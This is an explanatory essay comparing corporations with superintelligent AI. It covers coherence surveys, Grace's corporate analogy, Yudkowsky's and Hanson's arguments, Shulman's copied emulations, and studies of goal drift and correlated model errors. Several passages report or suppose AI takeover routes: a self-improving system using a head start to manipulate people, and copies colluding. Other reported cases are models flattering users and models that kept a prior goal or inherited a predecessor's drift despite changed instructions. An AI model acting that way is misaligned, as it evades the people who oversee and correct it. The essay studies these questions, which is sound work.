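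Within each category (living creatures, AI models and organizations), the entities that people ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warns that they may have understood the question in different ways.

The comparison between categories was more favourable to organizations. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that organizations' internal rules may let them direct many people towards a more coherent goal than those people could achieve alone. If so, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make single models more powerful. But Sohl-Dickstein also offers a more mundane explanation, that the raters didn't know how to compare a corporation with a person. At least one rater ranked every organization above every individual in intelligence,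 reasoning that organizations consist of people.

Critics objected that the survey measured how coherent things look, not how coherent they are. A simple thing is easy to describe, so it seems to have a single purpose. An oak looks coherent because it does little besides grow, but in a box with a lever that released water, it would die of thirst, while a rat might learn to press the lever. The rat behaves in more complicated ways, yet it is better at getting what it needs in an unfamiliar place. Sohl-Dickstein also concedes that people may mistake plans they can't understand for a lack of plans. A company with subsidiaries in forty countries could look incoherent for this reason alone.

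The list of organizations creates another problem. If organizations become well known by being either very clever or very single-minded, a list of well-known ones will leave out most that are neither. Among the rest, the less clever will tend to be more single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated among organizations in general. Critics also pointed out that the United States Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence but still makes laws that bind everyone in the country.

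Sohl-Dickstein treats an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share that it uses coherently. An organization with a capability of 100 that uses 40 percent of it coherently would have an effective capability of 40, compared with 9 for an organization with a capability of 10 that uses 90 percent. A fall in coherence therefore doesn't make an entity harmless if its total capability grows faster than its coherence falls.

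Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot, and it is too small and subjective to be strong evidence against the experiments with real choices. Later work on AI models measured how much the models' errors vary instead of asking for opinions. For organizations, Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring the share of staff, money or time that goes to activities unrelated to the mission. A charity that spends a third of its staff's hours on disputes between departments would score worse than one that spends a tenth. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as part of the mission. Fundraising, for example, does not directly serve a charity's mission, but the charity would close without it.

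## Whether corporations are already superintelligences

Some writers claim that corporations already are the superintelligences that people fear AI will become. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so this claim goes further than ranking organizations above people in intelligence, as a rater in Sohl-Dickstein's survey did. If these writers are right, humanity has lived with superintelligences for centuries and should be able to learn from the experience.

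### "Very old, very slow AIs"

An early version of the claim is Cosma Shalizi's *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). Futurists use "the Singularity" for a coming time when machines, usually superhuman AIs, will change human life beyond recognition. Shalizi, a statistician, argues that the Singularity began with the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. It left behind markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a vast scale, keep expanding, and treat even the people inside them "like straw dogs". But Shalizi doesn't call these systems intelligent agents, and says they have a "drive" to expand because "purpose" would make them sound too human.

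Also in 2010, the science fiction writer Charles Stross compared the rise of corporations to an alien invasion. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010), took a different view. He thought that in the financial crisis, greedy individuals had used companies such as Lehman Brothers and AIG to enrich themselves, often ruining the companies in the process. If that is right, the aims of Lehman Brothers' bosses were a better guide to its behavior than any aims of the bank itself.

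In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to computer hackers in Leipzig, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. Corporations are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. They replace employees much as a body replaces cells, and can remove a chief executive who harms them.

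Stross compares corporations to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. A company may exist to brew beer or build electric cars, but without revenue it will go bankrupt or a rival will buy it. It therefore has to pursue money whatever its other goals, just as a mammal has to breathe. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Stross admits that real companies are less single-minded than the paperclip maximizer, since they also expand into new areas and indulge whoever is in charge.

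Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, started from a similar story that Elon Musk had told, about an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) remarks that technology companies already try to behave like this, growing as fast as they can until no competitor is left. He had found it odd that a brilliant AI would never ask whether its plan was a good idea, but companies rarely ask either. Chiang writes that the people who run them are capable of asking, but the market doesn't reward them for it.

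The political scientist David Runciman includes states in the comparison, both in a talk at an AI conference, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), and in a book, *The Handover* (2023). He argues that people have built artificial agents with superhuman powers since the seventeenth century, and that these agents made us richer and healthier but also fought world wars. He calls this the First Singularity. In a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), he traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) begins by comparing the state to an automaton. Hobbes had lived through religious wars and hoped that a machine without beliefs or passions would keep people safer than a person could.

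### Two opposite lessons

Chiang concludes that the dangerous machines are already here. He worried much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about the prospect of superintelligent AI. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes the best-known line of his essay, that Silicon Valley's capitalists have imagined "a devil in their own image".

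Other people draw the opposite lesson, that if corporations are misaligned superintelligences, there seems little reason to fear another. They argue that corporations have goals that differ from humanity's and far more power than any individual, yet most people are still better off with them than without them. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, observes that people tend to choose between these lessons along political lines. He is more interested in a third group, who accept that companies can do harm and hope that the methods used to control companies will also work on AI.

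The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander accepts the likeness between corporations and AI. He argues that everybody who works at Facebook knows people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A future AI could likewise understand what people value and not care. But he rejects the likeness as evidence that fears about AI are mistaken. He compares that inference to concluding, because a fusion power station would resemble a star, that stars are the real fusion power stations and engineers will never build one.

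Several readers thought this unfair to Chiang, whose subject was capitalism and who used AI only to illustrate it. Much of the essay reads that way. But Chiang also wrote that the sincerity of people's fears about AI doesn't mean the fears "reflect a real threat", and Amazon's behaviour is no evidence for that claim. The optimistic lesson, that AI would be as tolerable as a company, has the same weakness, because it depends on whether the things that make companies tolerable are also true of AI.

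Shalizi has since taken the comparison in another direction. *AI as social technology*, written with the political scientist Henry Farrell, argues that large AI models belong with markets and bureaucracies, none of which has intentions, and that it is a mistake to see the models as agents in the making. A price condenses a great deal of information about production into one number, a census condenses a population into a few tables, and a language model does something similar with huge collections of text. This view works quite well for a model that summarizes documents. It works less well when a user gives a model a goal and leaves it to work for hours, because the easiest way to predict what the model will do next is to ask what would serve the goal.

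### Replacing "AI" with "corporation"

In 2022, Katja Grace made a careful argument for the optimistic lesson. Grace set out the standard case that superhuman AI will probably be a catastrophe, then replaced "AI" with "corporation" throughout.

| Step | The case about AI | The same case about corporations |
|---|---|---|
| They have goals | Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are more useful | Corporations probably pursue goals, because doing so is valuable for them too |
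| The goals are bad | Nobody knows how to specify good goals or instil them, and most goals give a reason to seize control | Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly human goals, and one that wants only revenue has a reason to gain power |
| They can win | Such systems could take control, either quickly through new technology or slowly by gathering resources | Corporations are far more intelligent than individuals, so they could take control in the same ways |

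A few details don't carry over, such as the role of machine learning, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on them. The argument about corporations points to real problems, but hardly anyone expects companies to end the human race. Their goals overlap enough with ours that many people are glad they exist, and other organizations mostly keep them under control. So the standard argument seems to prove too much.

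The obvious replies are that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, and that perhaps they aren't clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace accepts that any of these might be right, but then anyone arguing for AI risk has to mention them and show that AI will be different in those respects. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

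Two AI safety researchers, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, answered the challenge by arguing that corporations differ from AI at the last step. A corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity as a whole, because it employs only a small part of humanity. Even a company with two million employees has only 0.025 percent of the world's people. Its members only partly share its goals, and coordinating them is difficult. AI developers, by contrast, will keep building more capable systems. An AI slightly smarter than a person might be no more dangerous than a company, but Jenner and Treutlein expect that some later system will be able to overpower everyone.

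One reader objected that the rest of the world will also advance in the meantime. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a much smaller force with modern weapons could probably have done the same. Yet no soldier today can take over even a small city alone, because other people have modern weapons too. Soldiers who want to seize power have to persuade many others to join them in secret, and such plots often fail. Similarly, people could use some AI systems to restrain others, unless the systems colluded. One of the pair admitted that their reply hadn't dealt with this objection well, but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to manage it.

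Another critic thought that Grace had chosen the wrong organizations. The largest governments are far more powerful than any company, and their record is worse. They have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have seized great power over their own people with terrible results. Companies have never threatened the world with nuclear weapons, but no government would allow it. The critic suggests that if we were advising a planet whose people had never formed any group larger than a family, it would be misleading to describe only what companies had done here. Runciman similarly notes that even the most powerful companies have neither an army nor a currency, and that when Mark Zuckerberg proposed a currency for Facebook, the American Treasury quickly stopped it.

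This weakens Grace's argument more than it may seem. The Cuban missile crisis could have led to a nuclear war that neither leader wanted. If "government" replaces "corporation", the conclusion of the standard case is no longer absurd. It is still too strong, because no government has ruled everybody or lasted forever. The critic doubts that the record of governments clearly favours either side.

### Airliners and board games

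Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped create, checks corporations against a list of the properties that could make an AI dangerous.

Companies do best on work that many people can do at once. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because hundreds of people can each work on a different part. Companies have less of an advantage when the work can't be divided. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have found its best player or hired a better one, but it would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against people around the world who chose their moves together over the internet.

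Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like playing Go than designing an airliner. A company's plans are usually worse than those its cleverest employee could have made, and often worse than those the chief executive could have made alone. Share prices sometimes fall as soon as a company announces a decision, which suggests that outsiders saw a mistake the company had missed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, applies them to companies:

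- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Companies don't have it, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute.
- Collective superintelligence comes from combining many lesser minds. Companies come closest to this kind, because they can design every part of a phone at once or sell coffee in thousands of places. But Bostrom keeps the term for systems far more powerful than any existing organization.
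- Quality superintelligence consists in thinking better thoughts. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity before Einstein.

Miles uses a simple model to show why adding people to a group is a poor substitute for better ideas. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve around 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a group always picks its members' best idea. The best of two ideas then averages 111, the best of 100 averages 150, and the best of 1,000 averages 165. Asking all eight billion people on Earth would raise the average only to about 228. The model overstates what real groups gain, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. With a correlation of one half between any two people's ideas, the best of 1,000 averages only 146.

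The group also has to recognize its best idea. In 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, with the help of a move that a human commentator first took for a mistake. A team of human players might have thought of that move but would almost certainly have voted it down. Miles concludes that a company's strategy can't be much better than its decision makers can recognize.

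AI has passed this limit in some fields. Programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years, and by late 2026 AI models had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve. Today's models are not superintelligent at everything, since they are less reliable at some tasks that most people find easy. But AI has already shown the kind of superiority that companies most clearly lack.

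### How fast a company can think

A company can do a lot of work in a day and still take months to answer a letter. Miles compares this to mailing data on a disk. The disk can hold more than a slow internet connection could carry in a week, but none of the data arrives until the disk does. Adding employees increases how much work the company can do, but it doesn't make any of them think faster.

Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must be done in sequence. Ninety people could share the other 90 days of work and finish the project in 11 days. Nine thousand people would still need just over 10. Ninety workers who each thought ten times as fast would finish in 1.1 days, because they would also get through the sequential steps faster.

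Today's AI models write text and code far faster than a person can, and developers can run many of them at once. They still have to wait for laboratory experiments, deliveries and signatures, so tasks that depend on these don't speed up nearly as much.

Slowness also makes companies easier to control. Miles points out that they react so sluggishly that even governments can sometimes keep up with them.

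### Employees who can say no

The members of a company don't always share the same goals. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of prison, or because it would interfere with a holiday. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company might gain, but the people who arranged it would bear most of the risk and get little of the benefit. Yudkowsky accepts that tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths, but notes that even they consisted of people who would have objected to being turned into paperclips. Companies rarely act against the personal interests of everybody in them, though a board of directors could conceivably end up destroying everyone, including the directors.

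Employees' ability to refuse protects people from a corporate paperclip maximizer much better than from ordinary wrongdoing. Thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened false accounts instead of refusing. They had families and mortgages, and no single false account seemed like a catastrophe. A company's staff are most likely to stop it when the harm is obvious and would also fall on them.

An AI model has no family and no fear of prison to deter it from breaking the law. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and in late 2026 the models often do, but this training sometimes fails. It can also fail in the same way for every copy of a model, whereas a hundred clerks asked to break the law would each make their own decision. Copies of one model may also be easier to unite behind a goal than human employees.

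### Why good companies don't take over

A company can replace its software, its managers and its strategy, but it can't redesign the brains that do most of its thinking. Yudkowsky finds that companies show little interest even in the improvements they could make. Hardly any have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Perhaps the forecasts embarrass managers who promised to meet the deadline. When companies do try to improve how they think, they often end up with more procedures and meetings.

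Competition should improve companies over time if badly run ones go bankrupt and well-run ones survive, much as natural selection adapts species. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that this happens only very slowly. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary a great deal and many fail, but they can't copy themselves. A bacterium divides into two almost identical bacteria, whereas a new company set up by a large one may have nothing of what made its parent successful.

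A simplified calculation shows how much inheritance matters. Suppose companies have an average efficiency of 100, and those that survive to found new companies have an average of 110. The new companies will average 110 if they inherit the whole advantage, but 100.5 if they inherit only a twentieth of it. If selection is equally strong each time, ten generations would raise the average to 200 with full inheritance and to 105 with a twentieth.

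Branwen asks why all of today's companies aren't descendants of one superbly efficient company from fifty years ago. Big differences in efficiency persist between firms in the same industry, and the troubles of the Medici bank five centuries ago look much like those of banks today. Bankruptcy also reveals little about what went wrong. It gives one piece of information about millions of decisions, so nobody can be sure whether the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a new law caused the failure. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, adding that much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be duplicated.

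However, *Selection pressures on company behaviour* (2018) argues that company cultures do evolve, because people take them along when they change jobs or start firms. Runciman thinks modern states and corporations differ from their ancient forerunners mainly in being easier to copy. Denmark and South Korea are both prosperous but have little else in common, which Runciman takes to suggest a blueprint that works almost anywhere.

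These claims can be reconciled. Anyone can copy a company's legal form, accounting rules and organization chart, which is why companies are everywhere, but the judgement of the people who run a good one is much harder to copy. A fast-food chain can open thousands of similar restaurants because it has written down nearly everything that matters in a kitchen. A research laboratory can't write down that much of what matters in its work, and a government can't reproduce a better-run neighbour by borrowing its constitution.

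Software doesn't have this difficulty. As Branwen notes, a copy of the game-playing program AlphaZero performs exactly as well as the original, and programmers can alter it, test the result and keep whatever works. The same is true of today's language models. When Runciman wrote *The Handover*, AI systems were only starting to write their own code. By late 2026 they write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do part of the research that produces their successors. People still direct this work, and it is not yet clear how fast it could go without them. But no company has ever been able to improve its employees' minds this way.

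### Rivals of the same size

Even a company that wanted to take over the world would have to deal with competitors as large as itself, with governments, and with suppliers and customers who could refuse to trade with it. The people it faces think as fast as its own employees and are just as clever. Rivals that feel threatened can form an alliance larger than the company.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI might not face such rivals for long. Suppose one AI project is two months ahead of the next when its system begins to improve itself, and the system thinks a hundred times as fast as a person. The system has the equivalent of almost 17 years to think before the rival catches up. If it used that time to invent new weapons, or to learn to manipulate people extremely well, it might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

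In late 2026, several companies have models of broadly similar ability, and all of them depend on chip makers, power stations and governments. In these respects, today's AI systems are closer to corporations than to the paperclip maximizer. But corporations have stayed comparable to their rivals for centuries because they all rely on human minds, and AI developers have no similar assurance that their models will stay comparable.

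### Goals that nobody intended

The comparison is most useful for understanding how a system can pursue something that hardly anyone in it wants. Stross cites World Health Organization figures showing that road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. No car maker, oil company or road builder wants those deaths; each just wants to sell more of what it makes. Similarly, an AI could do great harm without wanting to, if the harm was a side effect of what its developers had rewarded.

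In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly adds that supervision doesn't help much when the supervisors share the goal they are supposed to check. Companies pay executives and directors partly in stock options, so the people who could restrain a company gain financially when it doesn't restrain itself. O'Reilly compares money in a business to petrol in a car, which a driver has to monitor but which isn't the purpose of the trip. Wells Fargo's largest unit made a comparable mistake when it treated its sales figure as the goal. AI developers run into the same difficulty when they reward a model for answers that people rate highly and end up with a model that flatters people.

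Law can improve what such a system does without changing what anybody in it wants. Four-wheel brakes were an optional extra on cars in the 1930s, and seat belts weren't standard in the 1950s. Cars are much safer now, and Stross credits regulation. But he also describes how regulation fails. Regulators need people who understand an industry, and most of those people come from it. The lawyer who led the abolition of America's net neutrality rules had once worked for the telephone company Verizon. Regulators can also act too late. By the time Europe's top court ruled that Uber was a taxi service, the company had spent eight years driving competitors out of business.

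A company's own rules can be just as unreliable. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put safety above profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman took this as a sign that an organization's structure matters as much as the algorithms it builds or the brains of its leaders. But within a week, employees and investors had forced the board to take Altman back.

Comparing corporations to superintelligences misleads people when they assume that the methods used to restrain corporations would work equally well on AI. A court can fine a company and imprison its directors, which deters others. The case can take several years because the company will still be much the same when the court rules. An AI system has no directors to imprison, and its developer may have replaced it with a stronger one before the case is heard. For now, the law can still control AI through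 the companies that build and run it, but this relies on the same executives and boards that have so often failed to restrain their own companies.

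## The argument that copies of one AI would make a more unified organization

A company's employees want different things, so it uses bonuses, managers, accountants and rule books to get them to pursue one goal. If it could copy its most trusted employee, it might need much less of this. Several writers expect AI to make such copying possible and think organizations staffed by copies of one mind could be far more unified than human firms.

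### Test one mind, then copy it

Shulman made an early version of this argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). It concerns brain emulations, programs that would imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. Nobody has built one, but much of the argument applies to any mind that runs as software.

The owner of an emulation can save it and start any number of copies from the saved state. All the copies begin with the same motives and loyalties, so the owner has good reason to examine one candidate far more thoroughly than an employer could a job applicant. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. A tax office, for example, could offer bribes to a thousand copies of a would-be inspector, each in a slightly different way, and no copy would know about the others.

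If the candidate passes, the office makes as many copies of it as it needs inspectors. The copies won't stay identical, because they'll have different experiences. An inspector who spends a year among struggling bakers may start to overlook their unpaid bills. In Shulman's scheme, each copy therefore agrees that the office will delete it after a limited time and start a fresh one from the saved state. The office then always has inspectors whose motives it has tested and who haven't had time to change.

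Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Many people would refuse to join one, but some believe that a person survives as long as someone with the same psychology carries on. For them, having one copy deleted might be no worse than forgetting a night out. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. People who don't believe they would survive might still accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

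Shulman expects competition to favour such groups. An owner could save an emulation when it was most alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The owner could also teach millions of copies by different methods and keep only the best. If cheap copying pushed wages down to the cost of the hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid emulations that refused to be deleted.

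### The same loyalty for good or bad ends

The effect on everyone else would depend on what the copied mind wants. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal emulation, perhaps one copy for every resident, and replace them before any began to doubt their orders. It could use them to enforce a liberal constitution and a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or to make a dictatorship permanent.

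Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. If the population were ordinary people, each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware, and might regard the loss as routine.

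Copying could also help rivals keep agreements. Suppose two states that distrust each other want to ban a dangerous technology. They could send joint inspection teams made up of AI copies from both sides, give each inspector an independent way to raise the alarm, and let the inspectors send only short public messages. If the states regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version, the inspectors couldn't bring home military secrets. Each side could then open its territory to inspection with less fear of helping the other attack it.

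Shulman concludes that superorganisms would increase the danger that one power with bad values takes over the world, but reduce the danger that unrestrained competition destroys most of what people care about. He therefore recommends carefully selecting and testing the earliest emulations to shape their character.

### A firm of copied managers

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies a similar idea to companies, imagining future AI systems that can do basically any job a human can. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee about 200,000 employees. An AI in his job could have copies of itself replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and answer every customer. Patel thinks such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, because all its workers would seek only the company's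 profit.

The copies would learn different things, so Patel adds a central model that absorbs what they have learned and sends out new specialists. Instead of sentences, the copies could exchange the numbers a model uses internally to represent ideas, so Patel expects almost no miscommunication. If each handover preserved 99 percent of an instruction's intent, 94 percent would remain after six handovers, compared with about half if each preserved 90 percent. Patel also notes that putting an idea into a few words forces people to find what matters in it, so a firm may not want its copies to share everything.

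Patel is only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he still found it plausible that AI workers would bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model. But he thought that AI might take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, and that most jobs require a lot of company-specific knowledge.

Other writers reached similar conclusions earlier. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, expected strong incentives to copy a capable AI many times and let the copies share what they found. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that if a company's AI workers all served its chief executive, the company would avoid nearly all the costs of differences in values, such as monitoring and auditing. It could then grow much larger than today's companies. Dai thought some countries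 might put their whole economy under copies of one AI serving a supreme leader, which is close to the danger Shulman described.

The table matches these proposals to the human devices they would replace.

| Human device | Why firms need it | Proposed replacement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Employees have aims of their own | Copies of a worker whose loyalty the firm has tested | The test misses a flaw, and every copy has it |
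| Hierarchy | One manager can't oversee everyone | Copies of one manager at every level | The copies see different parts of the business |
| Accounts | Headquarters can't see what branches do | A central model that absorbs what the copies learn | Some of what they learned gets lost |
| Rules | People judge similar cases differently | Fresh copies of the same saved judge | Different instructions lead to different judgements |

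### Who watches the copies

Even if all this worked inside the firm, it wouldn't help the firm's owners. Patel expects the principal-agent problem between the firm and its shareholders to get worse, since the AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. At Wells Fargo, an internal investigator and several regional executives objected to what the bank was doing, but a firm of copies might contain nobody with a reason to object. Shareholders could insist on auditors that are copies of a different AI, as in Shulman's inspection teams. Patel also expects the market to remain a check, because a firm that loses touch with its customers loses money. But this check is slow and doesn't stop a firm that makes money by doing harm.

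A similar problem arises between an AI and its developers. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers might be able to design an AI that doesn't want to shirk. But a reward, like a contract, can't cover every situation in advance, so developers can't be sure what the AI has learned to pursue. If it has learned the wrong goal, the copies may work together smoothly towards something the developers didn't intend.

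### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who had been writing about emulations since the 1990s, was not persuaded. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he argues that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Suppose ten copies with the same goal find ten equally urgent jobs. If they reason in exactly the same way, they may all start on the same job. If each picks a job at random, they will start on 6.5 different jobs on average. A list that assigns one job to each copy would solve this, but the organization would then rely on a rule as well as on shared values.

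Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade can cheaply provide most of the gains that Shulman expects from shared values. An emulation could agree, before its creation, to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. The threat of starvation has long pushed farmers to use their land well, without any devotion to a superorganism. A superorganism would need property rights anyway, to stop other groups' copies from robbing or enslaving its members. Hanson thinks that once these rights exist, applying them among its own members would cost little extra.

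Contracts capture more of the possible gain when work is easier to measure. In Holmström's example of the salesperson, even the best contract lost half the possible gain, and better measurement reduced the loss. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for work that is easy to measure, such as selling bread. Loyal copies would have a bigger advantage in work such as basic research, where a firm may wait years to learn whether an employee's effort was worthwhile.

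Hanson uses evidence from biology and history to argue that larger systems tend to share values less. The parts of one brain share values more than the members of a family or a species do, and the members of a team or a firm share them more than citizens of a nation do. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values tend to diverge, and finding and removing the differences can take a lot of work. Shulman could answer that an organization of AI copies could restore its members from a saved state, which no nation has been able to do. This is a good reason to expect larger unified groups than in the past, but finding the differences would still take work.

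Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that every part of a mind can consult, and doubts that they are so easy to separate from the rest of what a mind does. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment that supports this doubt, in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws and the model then also advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin. Training that seemed to concern only one skill had changed the model's behaviour in unrelated matters. Giving copies different specialist training could likewise change what they pursue, so a firm would have to retest their loyalties afterwards.

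Making minds even more loyal may also impair other traits, such as mental agility. Hanson expects this tradeoff because evolution and culture have been fitting people for loyal teams for a very long time.

In a note added to the essay, Hanson concedes that if it is efficient to train one emulation intensively and have its copies do many different jobs, those copies will agree on values more easily and so coordinate a bit better. He sees no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. He and Shulman agree that copying helps coordination, but disagree about how large a group it could unite, from a team to a large company to the whole world.

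### Whether specialists can become one mind again

Replacing copies often also limits what an organization can learn. Hanson expects much less innovation if the organization uses only short-lived copies of one central mind. If it lets copies adapt to their jobs, there may be no easy way to combine them again, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

AI developers now face this problem because they often train several specialists from one model and then try to combine them. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, did this with six specialists in areas such as following instructions, interpreting images and general reasoning. Averaging the models' internal numbers kept only 24 percent of the specialists' average improvement over the original model, and the averaged model did worse than the original in two of the six areas.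 More elaborate ways of combining the numbers kept at most 42 percent.

Their own method starts from the average and trains it further. The combined model answers questions in each area and is trained to favor the words that the specialist for that area rates as likely at each point. After a final round of training on the areas that lagged behind, the combined model kept 97 percent of the improvement. It scored lower than the specialist in five of the six areas, as Hanson would have predicted, but always by less than one point out of 100.

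This makes Patel's central model more plausible than when he proposed it. But the specialists were only about 3.6 points better than the original model on average, and the researchers had suitable practice questions for every area. A firm would have to combine thousands of copies that had each learned something different about its customers, often with no test of what they knew. The study also measured only skills, not loyalties, so it can't show whether the combined model would still pass the tests that the original passed.

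### One model in many situations

A language model's behavior also depends on the text it is working from. If a firm tells one copy to cut costs and another to keep customers happy, the two may conflict much as finance and sales departments do, even though they have the same training.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models trade simulated shares to maximize profit, while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, all the newer models they tested kept to the goal almost perfectly. But when the same models took over from an older model that had already strayed from the goal, several of them strayed too. GPT-5.1 was the only model tested that resisted consistently across the trading experiments.

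In another test, the researchers changed a model's instructions after 15 rounds from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually adopted it.

These results expose a weakness in Shulman's plan to replace copies before they drift. A new copy that takes over a half-finished job has to read what its predecessor did, and that record can pass on the drift the replacement was supposed to remove. Human officials have a similar problem when they inherit their predecessors' files. An organization could limit the record to bare facts, but the new copy would then know less about the job. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may resist bad examples better.

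### Errors that no number of copies can remove

Suppose the copies do remain alike, and a firm asks many of them to estimate the cost of a new factory. Let *s* be the variance of one judge's error and *c* the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The sum of *n* judges' errors has a variance of *ns* + *n*(*n* − 1)*cs*, where the first part comes from the judges' own variances and the second from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their average:

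error variance of the average = *s*(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, but *c* remains. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges remove 45 percent of the error variance, and no number of judges removes more than half. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by at most 29 percent. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and noted that they tend to be low.

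The same two quantities determine how much judges disagree. If two judges are equally biased on average, the difference between their estimates has a variance of 2*s*(1 − *c*). The table shows both effects when *s* is 1.

| Correlation *c* | Error variance, 10 judges | Error variance, 1,000 judges | Variance of the difference between two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
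| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.2 |

For a given level of accuracy, a firm gains less from asking several judges when they agree more closely. Averaging the premiums quoted by several human underwriters would remove much of the variation among them, but if copies of one AI all quoted the same wrong premium, the average would be just as wrong.

Even different AI models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best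 single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question.

Using models from several companies seems to reduce shared errors only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that in one collection of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and only about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is also a weak check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test of 46 difficult science questions in which four models all got the same six wrong. When models from two companies chose the same wrong option, repeated runs of each model had mostly chosen it too.

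Hadfield and Koh warn that the damage could spread beyond one firm if many firms use copies of the same AI, because their mistakes wouldn't cancel out across the economy. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

A firm can make its copies' errors less correlated by giving them different evidence. If one copy estimates a factory's cost from the builder's accounts and another from photographs of the site, they are less likely to make the same mistake. But they will also disagree more often, and the firm will need some way to settle the disagreement. A firm that wants its copies to check one another therefore has to give up some of the unity that made copies attractive.

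### Evidence that would favour each side

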